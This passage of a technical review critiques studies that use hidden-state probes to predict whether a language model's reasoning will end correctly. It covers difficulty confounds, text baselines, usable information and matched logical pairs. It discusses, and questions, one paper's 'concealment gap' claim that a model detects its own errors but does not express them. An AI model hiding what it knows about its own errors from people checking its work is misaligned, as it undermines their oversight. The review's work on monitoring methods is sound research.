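The share of mixed problems is 88% for q = 0.5 but 19% for q = 0.95. It is even lower when the success rate averages 95% but varies between problems, because the wrong answers concentrate on a few hard problems. Accurate models therefore provide little data for this test, and pairs from the same problem are not independent.

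### Kirin's logic test across questions

Kirin's study of early correctness signals is the clearest example of how a result changes as the controls get stronger. It uses Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The questions are the logic puzzles mentioned earlier, in which the model judges a statement using given facts and rules. Kirin sampled four answers to each question.

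The probe's input is an average of hidden states over the prompt and the 48-token window described earlier. Kirin takes this average at three layers in each of the four loops, which gives 24,576 numbers. Principal component analysis compresses these to a few dimensions, and a logistic regression then predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

Because the prompt is part of the average, the input favours information about the question. With a prompt of P tokens, the average is

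a = (P·p + 48·r) / (P + 48)

where p is the mean hidden state of the prompt and r is the mean over the reasoning. For a prompt of 152 tokens, the prompt has a weight of 76%. Two answers to the same question have exactly the same p, so their averages can differ only through r.

Across questions, the probe first seemed to have a large advantage over token confidence, which measures how probable the model found the tokens it wrote:

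| Questions | Baseline | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set (599) | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 |
| Second set (1,164) | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 |
| Second set (1,164) | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 |

The question features include the length of the prompt, the number of facts and rules, and the number of deductions the puzzle requires. They also include the correct option, which no one would have for a new question. Kirin added it because the hidden states carry information about it. In the first set, a probe trained to predict the model's choice picked the correct option for 70% of the model's wrong answers.

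Once these features join the baseline, the hidden states no longer predict better on their own. But equal AUROCs don't mean that the two contain the same information. If they did, combining them would leave the AUROC at about 0.68. If they were independent, and the scores were normally distributed, the combined AUROC would be

Φ(√(x₁² + x₂²)), where Φ(x₁) = 0.681 and Φ(x₂) = 0.683

which is 0.748. Kirin measured 0.734 for the combination, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109 and covers both possibilities, so the data can't show how much of the probe's signal is difficulty.

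The result is sensitive to small details of the analysis. Kirin's code didn't fix how questions are assigned to cross-validation folds, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random assignments. Earlier versions of the study also compressed the hidden states and the baseline features together, which left the few baseline features with almost no weight (only 0.011% in one dataset). The combined classifier therefore behaved like the probe alone and didn't control for those confounds.

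### Kirin's test within questions

The comparison within questions gives a clearer answer. In the second set, 43 held-out questions had both correct and incorrect answers, which made 73 pairs. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of them, compared with 52% for token confidence and question features. Question features can't help here because they are the same for both answers. Other tests gave these results:

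| Test | Pairs | Correct answer scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second logic set, held-out questions | 73 | 74% | 64% to 83% |
| Second logic set, all questions | 237 | 71% | 65% to 77% |
| First logic set, all questions | 209 | 68% | 60% to 76% |
| GSM8K | 253 | 53% | 45% to 61% |
| Second logic set, other version of the model | 102 | 57% | 46% to 67% |

In the tests on all questions, each answer's score still comes from a probe trained without its question. Kirin planned the test on held-out questions in advance but ran the other two logic tests on Ouro-RLTT after seeing that result. Their results agree well with the held-out result, so the probe detects something besides difficulty in these puzzles.

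Much of what the probe detects seems to be how soon the model will state its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer states its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe ranks 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. The second figure comes from just 52 pairs, so its margin of error is about 14 points, and a weaker signal could be present in those pairs too. The conclusion almost always comes after the 48 tokens that the probe reads, so the probe must be using early signs of it. A simple classifier that reads the same tokens as text ranks the pairs about as well.

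Whether this counts as reading correctness depends on why the wrong answers come early. If the model answers early because it skipped a deduction, the probe is detecting bad reasoning, as intended. If the model writes some answers tersely and makes more mistakes in those, the probe may be reading style. Kirin's data fit both explanations. Comparing pairs whose answers come at about the same point would help distinguish them, but that requires many more pairs.

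On GSM8K, the result is compatible with chance, with an interval of 45% to 61%. The model got about 95% of its readable answers right, and only 93 of the 2,000 problems supplied any pairs. Timing also differs little between correct and incorrect answers there. Ranking answers by when the model commits to them gives an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.78 on the logic puzzles. A result near chance would be expected if the probe mostly detects timing, but the interval is wide enough to allow a modest signal of another kind.

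The test on another version of the model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, was also inconclusive. Only 47% of its answers stated a conclusion within the token limit, and only 74 questions had both correct and incorrect answers. Kirin shortened the window to 32 tokens for this model, by the same rule as before. In most of the 20 openings he read, the model was inventing more answer options instead of reasoning about the puzzle, so there may have been little for the probe to detect.

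### Same-problem effects in nine-model data

Yuan and colleagues made a smaller comparison of the same kind for their probes on the last token of a trace. They sampled five traces for each of 50 mathematics problems and compared the scores of correct and incorrect traces on the problems that had both. They report Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means that the probe rated incorrect traces as more likely to be wrong.

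For normally distributed scores with equal spread, the earlier formula Φ(d/√2) converts d to an AUROC. The table adds this conversion and the AUROC across problems, which comes from separate test problems except for the 14B model, where only a cross-validated score is available:

| Model | Mixed problems | d | Same-problem AUROC, converted | AUROC across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.956 |
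| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 0.852 |

Among the four models with a positive d, the 3B model has the largest drop. Its probe is almost perfect across problems but would rank only about two thirds of same-problem pairs correctly, which suggests that much of its 0.956 score comes from problem difficulty. The drop is smaller for the 7B model and Llama, and the 14B model shows hardly any effect.

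Yuan and colleagues describe these results more favourably in their text than in their table. The text gives effects from 0.55 to 0.83, all with p below 0.05, but the table has none above 0.69, and an effect of 0.13 from at most 90 traces can't be significant. For the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, the sign is reversed, with p = 0.447. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small number of mixed problems. That is plausible, but then the only evidence for an error signal in this model comes from comparisons across problems.

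The way d is calculated may also reintroduce the effect of difficulty. If Yuan and colleagues pooled all the traces from mixed problems, the wrong group would contain more traces from hard problems, because a problem with four wrong traces and one right one contributes mostly to that group. Taking the difference within each problem and then averaging would prevent this, but they don't say which method they used. Pooling would also add differences between problems to the standard deviation, which makes d smaller, so it could raise or lower d overall.

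These probes were trained on one trace per problem, which encouraged them to rely on problem difficulty. A probe trained on differences between traces of the same problem might find a stronger signal. Kirin trained such probes to rank candidate answers from public datasets, using the score w·(h_A − h_B) for answers A and B. When he tested them on the model's own answers, the AUROC was only 0.35 to 0.48, but the test included just 16 questions. Many of the training answers had also been artificially corrupted, and their errors may differ from the model's real mistakes.

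### Picking the best of several traces

Selecting one of several traces is another same-problem test, because a probe that reads only difficulty would give all the candidates the same score. Yuan and colleagues sampled N traces for each problem and kept the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong. The table compares its accuracy with a random choice, a majority vote over the final answers, and an oracle that succeeds whenever at least one trace is correct:

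| Model | N | Random | Probe | Majority vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

With 12 traces from the 3B model, the probe beats random choice by 6 points, but part of this gain is probably noise. The expected accuracy of a random choice doesn't depend on N, but its three values in the table range from 0.56 to 0.60. Compared with their average, the probe's advantage is about 4 points. Over all six rows, the advantage averages 1.5 points.

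Even a modest same-problem signal should produce larger gains than those in the table. If a problem has six correct and six incorrect traces, and the scores are normally distributed with the d = 0.55 reported for the 3B model, the best-rated trace would be correct about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. The gain over all problems would be smaller, because many problems have few correct or few incorrect traces. Still, the small gains in the table don't support a strong same-problem signal.

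Majority voting does better in five of the six rows and ties in the other. It uses agreement between traces, which is often a sign that the answer is right and which a probe on one trace doesn't have. In Kirin's data too, the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included agreement between finished answers. But the early probe needs only the beginning of one answer.

Traces of the same problem can still differ in length and format, and in Kirin's first selection test, a selector that used only such features did about as well as the probe. The probe, applied to complete answers, picked one of four answers to each of 39 logic questions that had a mix of right and wrong answers. It picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. The simple selector, which used features such as length and the presence of a final-answer line, succeeded 35 times. On 26 of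 the questions, choosing any answer with a readable result guaranteed success. Kirin then sampled until every question had four readable answers. On 32 mixed questions, the probe picked a correct answer 27 times and the simple selector 24 times, compared with about 21 expected by chance. The difference of three questions between the probe and the simple selector is too small to show that the probe is better.

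## Can the visible text predict as well?

In Kirin's first selection test, a selector that used only features such as length did about as well as the probe. That selector is a text baseline, which does the same task as the probe but uses only the visible text, or features of it, and no hidden states. If a text baseline matches a probe, the probe's score gives no reason to think that the hidden states were needed. A probe that does better than the baseline doesn't prove that the hidden states contain something the text lacks, although researchers often conclude that it does.

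### The argument from the gap

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe on the hidden states predicts whether a trace ends correctly.
2. A classifier that reads the same text predicts this less well.
3. Therefore the hidden states contain information about correctness that is missing from the text.

Yuan and colleagues make this argument about the first step of a trace, where the probe for their 3-billion-parameter model has an AUROC of 0.787 and a classifier based on word counts has 0.590. They call the difference of 0.197 the concealment gap and conclude that the model detects its own errors but doesn't express them. Correct and wrong first steps also didn't differ significantly in length (p = 0.211) or in how many numbers they contained (p = 0.726), and almost none contained hedges.

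The second premise is less certain than it looks from these two AUROCs. The probe's 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, and the paper reports no interval for the word-count classifier. It also gives the sample size as 89 traces in one place and 200 in another. An AUROC of 0.590 has a margin of error of about 0.12 with 89 traces and 0.08 with 200, so the true gap could be much smaller than 0.197.

The two classifiers may also have had different inputs. The hidden state at the end of the first step depends on both the problem statement and the step, but Yuan and colleagues describe the text classifier as receiving only the step. Part of the gap could therefore come from problem difficulty. They report no text classifier for complete traces, so their best-known result, an AUROC of 0.953, has no such comparison. They compare that result with the model's stated confidence (0.674) and agreement among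 five sampled answers (0.823), but neither is a classifier trained on the text.

A larger experiment with matched inputs could fix all of this. Even then, the conclusion would not follow from the premises.

### The text determines the hidden states

Once a model's weights are fixed, its hidden states depend only on the prompt and the text written so far. Chance affects them only by changing which tokens the model writes.

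If F is the calculation that the model performs, then h = F(text), and a probe's score s(h) is the same as s(F(text)). Anyone who has the text and a copy of the model can reproduce the score exactly. In information theory, the data-processing inequality makes the same point:

I(h; Y) ≤ I(text; Y)

Here Y is the label and I is Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another with unlimited computation. Subhnil and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own probes and note that no probe on hidden states can outperform the best possible probe on the text.

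For an unfinished trace, the best possible prediction from the text is the continuation value, and no predictor that uses the hidden states can improve on it. For a finished trace, a predictor that can solve the problem and check the answer needs only the text. If a probe outperforms a text classifier, it therefore shows that this particular classifier failed to extract information that the text contains.

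Four short sums show how large such a gap can be:

| Line | Second number is 3 | Result is 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | no | no | yes |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | no | yes | no |
| 2 + 3 = 4 | yes | no | no |

A linear classifier on word counts adds α to the score when the second number is 3 and β when the result is 5. The correct lines then score 0 and α + β, and the incorrect ones score β and α, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any α and β. Now suppose a model works out each sum, and one coordinate of its hidden state is 1 when the result matches and 0 when it doesn't. A linear probe on that state has an AUROC of 1.

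The gap is as large as it can be for a classifier that does no worse than chance, even though every sum is visible in the text. A small decision tree that checks the second number and then the result closes the gap without using hidden states.

### Usable information

In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues gave this point an exact form in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. They measure information relative to a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear classifiers. For an input X and a label Y, the uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any reader f in the family can reach:

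H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X)

The usable information is the amount by which the input lowers that loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

In the example with the four sums, a reader without any input does best by giving each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit per line. A logistic regression on word counts also does best by answering one half every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. It is 1 bit for both the decision tree and a linear probe on the hidden state.

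If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information, and processing the text cannot increase it. When V is limited to fewer functions, processing can increase usable information, for example when a model represents a sum as a single coordinate. Each layer of the network can do the same, which is why a probe can become more accurate at later layers.

The argument then supports only a much weaker conclusion, that a linear probe can extract more information from the hidden states than this text classifier can extract from the text. That may still matter, since a probe that clearly outperforms a classifier based on word counts must use more than word counts. But the size of the lead depends on the text classifier as much as on the probe.

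### Text baselines from weak to strong

The weakest baseline uses only the length of the trace. Next come word counts, usually in a form called TF-IDF, which gives each word in a text the value

(number of times it occurs in the text) × log(N / number of texts that contain it)

where N is the number of texts. If "wait" occurs twice in a trace and in 10 of 100 traces overall, its value is 2 × log 10, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. A word that occurs in every trace gets 0. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each word. This resembles a probe on averaged layer-0 activations, except that every word can have its own weight.

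Hand-made features can capture more of a trace's structure. Subhnil and colleagues use eleven, including how often sentences derive something, verify something or backtrack from an earlier attempt. They identify these kinds of sentence from lists of typical words. Other features describe the order in which the kinds follow one another, the position of the final answer, and the number and length of sentences. A boosted-tree classifier adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones, so it can learn combinations of features. For instance, it can learn that a late answer is a bad sign only in a trace with little verification.

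The strongest readers are language models fine-tuned to predict the label. They can use word order and meaning, and in principle can follow an argument. But they have millions of adjustable weights, so training on a few hundred questions may give results that depend on chance. Kirin tried two such readers, DeBERTa-v3-large and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

### Probes and text baselines side by side

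The table shows results for predicting correctness across problems. Kirin's classifiers all read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Subhnil and colleagues' classifiers read complete traces:

| Test | Probe | Text baseline | Baseline AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, first step | 0.787 | TF-IDF | 0.590 | 0.197 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, 4B | 0.814 | Eleven features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.059 |
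| Subhnil and colleagues, 4B | 0.814 | Eleven features, boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.036 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, 8B | 0.809 | Eleven features, logistic regression | 0.738 | 0.071 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, 8B | 0.809 | Eleven features, boosted trees | 0.773 | 0.036 |
| Kirin, first set | 0.758 | TF-IDF | 0.641 | 0.118 |
| Kirin, first set | 0.758 | Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.552 | 0.206 |
| Kirin, first set | 0.758 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 | −0.012 |
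| Kirin, first set, new labels | 0.777 | Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.617 | 0.160 |
| Kirin, first set, new labels | 0.777 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.523 | 0.254 |
| Kirin, second set | 0.683 | Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.651 | 0.032 |
| Kirin, second set | 0.683 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.701 | −0.018 |

Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline without hidden states by at least 0.05. Their main probe, a small transformer, fell short for both models. Its lead would have passed 0.05 for both if they had only tried logistic regression on the baseline's eleven numbers, so the verdict depends on how well the baseline uses those numbers.

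They also removed the linear effect of five variables from the probe's scores: trace length, difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer is a number. The AUROC fell to 0.729 for the 4B model and 0.722 for the 8B model. This adjustment eliminated over a quarter of the probe's advantage over guessing, and some of what remains could come from other features of the text.

On Kirin's first set of logic questions, the probe's lead depends even more clearly on which text model it is compared with. The probe beats TF-IDF by 0.118 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.206) but has no measurable lead over DeBERTa (95% interval −0.081 to 0.054). A larger text model isn't necessarily better, since Qwen has several times as many parameters as DeBERTa but did worse than TF-IDF.

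The model often keeps writing after it has answered, and the original labels used its last answer. Kirin relabeled each response by its first final answer, which changed 77 of 1,745 labels. The probe's AUROC barely changed, but DeBERTa's fell from 0.770 to 0.523, which is close to chance.

The test set had only 29 wrong answers under the new labels, but that is probably not enough to explain such a large fall. DeBERTa may have learned to predict something specific to the last answer, but it did about as well as the probe on the second set, where Kirin used the first answer from the start. Unstable training is therefore a plausible explanation, especially as Kirin trained each reader with only one random seed. Repeating the training with several seeds would test this.

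A weak text baseline can mean that the text is hard to read, but it can also mean that the baseline needed more data or better training. Without the other results, the score of 0.523 would look like strong evidence for the argument from the gap, and the lead of 0.254 is larger than the one Yuan and colleagues report. The same caution about baselines applies to an earlier comparison that Kirin cites, by Afzal and colleagues (2025), in which a reader based on the language model BERT did worse than a probe.

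### What it means when the text does as well

When a text baseline matches a probe, the probe could be reading either logic or style, because the text contains both. DeBERTa could match a probe by following the deductions or by picking up on phrasing, and its AUROC doesn't show which. TF-IDF can hardly follow a deduction, so when it matches a probe, word choice and short phrases are enough to explain the probe's score.

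Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same logic question. On the 73 held-out pairs of the second set, TF-IDF ranked 75% correctly, the probe 74%, DeBERTa 72% and Qwen 62%. On all 237 pairs, TF-IDF ranked 76% correctly and the probe 71%. A signal in the wording of the first 48 tokens can produce these results, but problem difficulty can't, because both answers in a pair are to the same question. Such a signal also fits the earlier finding that the probe mostly detects which answers will come soon.

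The results on the first set are less clear. The probe beat DeBERTa by 0.096 over all pairs (95% interval 0.029 to 0.163), but DeBERTa was ahead on the 57 held-out pairs, 0.754 to 0.719. Kirin treats the all-pairs comparison as descriptive only, because the settings for each classifier were chosen using some of the same questions.

Across questions in the second set, the probe's lead over TF-IDF shrinks to 0.014 (interval −0.023 to 0.050) when both also get information about difficulty. The 0.118 lead on the first set came from a comparison without that information, so some of it may have reflected how well each classifier could estimate a puzzle's difficulty.

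### When the form of an answer gives it away

In some tasks, wrong answers simply look different. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small language models to write the conclusion of a logical argument. They then tried to predict whether the conclusion was correct, either from the hidden states or from ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete. They report AUROCs for transfer tests, in which the test data differ systematically from the training data:

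| Labels | Ten text features | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Language-model judges, strict (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Language-model judges, lenient (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

With the judges' labels, the text features beat the probe by about 13 points. This is because these models usually fail by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a classifier can detect most failures without assessing the logic. The hidden states must contain this information too, since the model has to represent what it is writing, but a linear probe measures it less directly.

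Another problem with the first row of the table is that its labels depend on the answer's wording. With keyword labels, an answer counts as correct if it shares enough words with the reference. If the reference is "the module is not tested", the wrong answer "the module is tested" might pass because it contains four of the five words. "Nobody has checked that component" means much the same as the reference but would fail because it contains none of them.

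A probe that detects which words an answer contains can predict such labels well, even if it has no information about validity. It also predicts them well on new material, because the same rule produces the labels there. Testing against shuffled labels wouldn't reveal the problem either.

Villuri and colleagues measured how inaccurate these labels were. Two language models judged the answers independently and agreed in 99% to 100% of cases. Under their strict standard, the share of correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers that passed the keyword test were wrong by that standard. Relabeling the answers also changed which predictors worked.

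The judges produce the labels by reading the text, so a strong enough reader must be able to predict those labels almost perfectly. No probe could therefore reveal anything about the labels that isn't in the text. The same is true of any study in which a language model labels finished text.

Using hidden states from before the answer avoids the problem of visible fragments, but not the problem of difficulty. At that point, a baseline with four features, including the number of premises, the depth of the argument and the length of the prompt, beat every probe in the transfer tests. Villuri and colleagues don't rule out that the hidden states contain something more, but they argue that an experiment of this kind can't show it while the visible answer could so easily explain the results.

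### A perfect probe for task format

The visible text can explain even a perfect score. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, set out to test whether a model represents three types of reasoning differently. Deduction draws a conclusion that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. They took 250 questions for each type, all from a single dataset:

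| Type | Dataset | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0, logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge, science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abduction | αNLI, choosing an explanation for two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues used Qwen3 14B, a 40-layer model, with its long reasoning mode turned off. At each layer, a logistic regression predicted the type of reasoning from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers and rose to 100% at layer 32. They then repeated the analysis with 5,000 random shufflings of the labels to see how often a result this good would occur by chance, and got p < 0.0002.

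Every deductive question comes from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so the labels for reasoning type and dataset are identical. A probe trained to recognise the dataset also reaches 100%. The perfect score, the signal's peak late in the network and the passed permutation test would usually count as excellent evidence, but here they can't show whether the probe detects reasoning type or dataset.

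The late peak doesn't require any reasoning either. All the prompts end with the same words, so the signal can only appear after layer 0, as with other last-token probes. The model also hasn't written anything yet at this point, so the probe can't be detecting how it reasons in writing.

Sahoo and colleagues ran three controls for format. First, they trained a classifier on the number of answer options alone. Its accuracy was 33.3%, which is chance. This is odd because the number of options identifies every αNLI question, so the classifier could have reached 66.7% by guessing one dataset for all the rest. The control therefore seems to have failed, and it doesn't show that the number of options is uninformative. Next, they left out αNLI, so every question had four options. The probe still separated the other two datasets almost perfectly, so it must be able to use something other than the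 number of options.

As their main control, Sahoo and colleagues regressed the dataset, the number of options and the response length out of the hidden states. Accuracy on the residuals was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

This control removes too much to support that conclusion. If μₖ is the mean hidden state for dataset k, a regression that includes the dataset as a variable leaves residuals of roughly

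r = h − μₖ

The residuals have a mean of zero in every dataset. Because the dataset and the type of reasoning are the same label, the mean is also zero for every type of reasoning, so a linear probe cannot separate the types. This would happen even if the model did represent deduction, induction and abduction separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal, and leave for later a version that removes only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

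The study does show that a perfect, highly significant score can be worthless as evidence about reasoning when a property of the text matches the label exactly. A text baseline would have shown this more simply. A rule that first checks for two options and then for a long passage would probably sort most of the prompts correctly.

A second analysis compared the hidden states of each written solution with those of a description of each type of reasoning, and picked the most similar description. It matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. Sahoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three datasets. But if the figure covers several hundred solutions, it is too far above the 33.3% expected by chance to be luck. It also depends on how well one short description represents a type of reasoning.

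Mixing datasets can also inflate a correctness probe's score. The model solved 183 of the LogiQA questions, 234 of the ARC questions and 228 of the αNLI questions. A classifier that recognises only the dataset, and scores each question by that dataset's success rate, would have an AUROC of 0.69 for predicting correct answers. Researchers who combine benchmarks should therefore report a separate AUROC for each one.

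### What a probe can still offer

A probe can be useful even if the visible text contains the same information. It may use less compute than an equally good text reader, give its result earlier, or improve a prediction when combined with the text.

A linear probe takes much less computation than a fine-tuned language model. The monitored model computes its hidden states anyway, and a probe on a state of 2,048 numbers adds only about 2,048 multiplications. A probe may also need fewer labeled examples, because the model has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text. Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.956 after training on only 20 problems. But simple text features also take little computation, and unlike a probe, they work for models whose hidden states are not public.

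A probe can give a warning before an answer is finished. Kirin's early probe added nothing measurable once several finished answers were available, so its value lies in not having to wait for them. This gives it a timing advantage over baselines that need finished answers, but not over a text classifier that reads the same 48 tokens.

Researchers can test whether a probe complements the text by adding the probe's score to a text baseline and measuring the gain. Kirin ran a similar test on GSM8K with a baseline of length and token confidence. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.797, with a 95% interval for the gain from 0.021 to 0.112. However, the token limit produced many false labels in this test, so the gain may partly reflect which answers were cut off.

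On the logic questions, the probe helped identify which answers to trust. When Kirin kept the 70% of answers with the highest probe scores, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when he ranked answers by length and token confidence. Of the roughly 430 answers kept from 614, that is about 32 errors instead of 50. Many of these answers had already stated their conclusion in the text that the probe read, but that doesn't matter for deciding which answers to trust. However, the baseline was weak, and a fine-tuned text reader might have done as well.

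Subhnil and colleagues provide the best evidence that a probe can add information. When they gave the boosted trees the probe's score as a twelfth feature, the AUROC rose by 0.034 to 0.041, depending on the model and on how they trained the probe. The combination reaches about 0.81 or 0.82, hardly more than the probe alone, so the probe seems to capture most of the information in the other eleven features and some that they lack. In Villuri and colleagues' test, by contrast, adding the hidden states to the ten text features brought no improvement, because the form of the answer already revealed most of the failures.

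## Keeping the wording fixed while the logic changes

In Villuri and colleagues' generation test, the form of a wrong answer usually revealed that it was wrong. Researchers can prevent this by supplying the texts themselves and controlling how they differ. In one kind of matched pair, the texts have the same words, length and format, but only one is valid. In the reverse kind, the texts have the same logic but differ in topic or style. A probe for validity should separate the texts in the first kind of pair and give similar scores to those in the second, while a probe for style should do the opposite.

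### Building the pairs

These two arguments contain exactly the same words:

- If the alarm rings, the door locks. The alarm rings. So the door locks.
- If the alarm rings, the door locks. The door locks. So the alarm rings.

The first is valid, but the second is not, because the door may lock for some other reason. A classifier based on word counts must give both the same score, and so must a probe on the token average at layer 0.

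A reverse partner for the first argument has the same logic but a new topic: "If the frost lasts, the harvest fails. The frost lasts. So the harvest fails."

One pair of the first kind isn't enough, because a probe could separate the two arguments by checking which half of the rule the second sentence repeats. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) solves this problem by using four forms of argument. With the alarm rule as the first premise, they are:

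| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm rings. | The door locks. | yes |
| The alarm does not ring. | The door does not lock. | no |
| The door locks. | The alarm rings. | no |
| The door does not lock. | The alarm does not ring. | yes |

Half of the arguments with a negation are valid, and so are half of those whose second premise is about the door. A linear classifier with one weight for each of these two features has an AUROC of 0.5, for the same reason as in the earlier example of the four sums.

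*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses looser pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". As in same-problem comparisons, subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels what the two sentences share. The false sentence changes the noun instead of adding "not", so a probe can't succeed by detecting negation, though it could still succeed by detecting that "Sun" and "star" often occur together.

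### The same logic across topics

In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a large set of texts that do the reverse, keeping the logic fixed while the wording changes. They had GPT-5 write 30 abstract proofs of 8 to 16 steps and then rewrite each one for 20 topics in four languages. In the weather version of one proof, "if A then B" becomes "If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop." In the finance version, the same line is a rule about when a firm can pay its interest.

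Six models read these texts without answering any question. At the final layer, Zhou and colleagues computed the step averages m₁ to m_T. They then compared the texts by their step averages, by the changes from one step average to the next, and by curvature. Curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive step averages, so it is high where the path turns sharply. These are the mean similarities for Qwen3 0.6B:

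| Quantity compared | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step averages | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Changes between steps | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Curvature, steps in random order | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The step averages depend mostly on the language. Shared logic matters more than topic or language only for the changes and the curvature. The other five models show the same pattern.

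This is discouraging for probes on the trace average, which keeps the step averages but discards their order. Averaging the changes instead wouldn't help, because all the intermediate steps cancel:

(1/(T − 1)) Σₜ (mₜ₊₁ − mₜ) = (m_T − m₁)/(T − 1)

A trained probe might still detect information about logic in the trace average, because it can pick out a small component even though similarity scores reflect the largest ones.

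It is also unclear how much of the similarity comes from logic. Two versions of the same proof have the same kinds of sentence in the same order, for example two conditionals, then a general rule, then a plain fact. Some steps begin with the same reference to earlier lines, such as "From [1] and [5]". The path through the hidden states may turn at the same places because the sentence forms change there. The test with shuffled steps doesn't rule this out, since it also breaks up the sequence of sentence forms.

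The experiment can't measure sensitivity to errors either, because the proofs are all meant to be valid. Zhou and colleagues note that they can't relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's answers because they didn't study generation.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues added false conclusions to the 600 English proofs from this dataset. In each trial, a model is given the premises and one candidate conclusion, and must answer yes or no to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 trials use the true conclusion, and half use a false one that differs from it by a single edit.

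Qwen3 0.6B answered yes in all 1,200 trials, for an accuracy of 50%. It also answered yes every time when the two options were in the opposite order. From its answers alone, one would conclude that it can't tell a valid conclusion from an invalid one.

A linear probe on the hidden state at the answer token could tell them apart. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the 30 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure, using nested selection to choose the layer. The AUROC was 0.964 (95% interval 0.950 to 0.976) and at least 0.90 on every structure. The probe therefore works on proofs with a new structure, although their topics also occur in the training data.

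However, 527 of the 600 false conclusions add or remove a negation, so the figure of 0.964 mostly describes how well the probe handles those. To cover other kinds of error better, Villuri and colleagues generated 503 more false conclusions by fixed rules. The results for the combined set were:

| Edit that makes the conclusion false | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Negating the main clause, by rule | 329 | 0.994 |
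| Adding or removing a negation, by language model | 527 | 0.985 |
| Changing "some" to "all" | 106 | 0.975 |
| Swapping roles within the sentence | 46 | 0.917 |
| Swapping parts between two joined clauses | 27 | 0.864 |
| Replacing one entity with another | 68 | 0.76 to 0.81 |

The two kinds of swap come closest to the ideal matched pair. In one example, the true conclusion is that the application builds and the module is marked as tested, while the false one is that the module builds and the application is marked as tested. Of the 73 swaps, 70 use exactly the same words as the true conclusion, and the other three differ only in grammatical endings. The AUROC for all 73 is 0.897, which a classifier that only counts words could not achieve.

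### Validity mixed with plausibility

A false conclusion may also sound odd on its own. To find out how much this helps the probe, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises in one test and replaced them with those of another proof in a second:

| Input | All trials | Role swaps only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct premises and candidate | 0.962 | 0.915 |
| Premises of another proof and candidate | 0.828 | not given |
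| Candidate alone | 0.817 | 0.592 |

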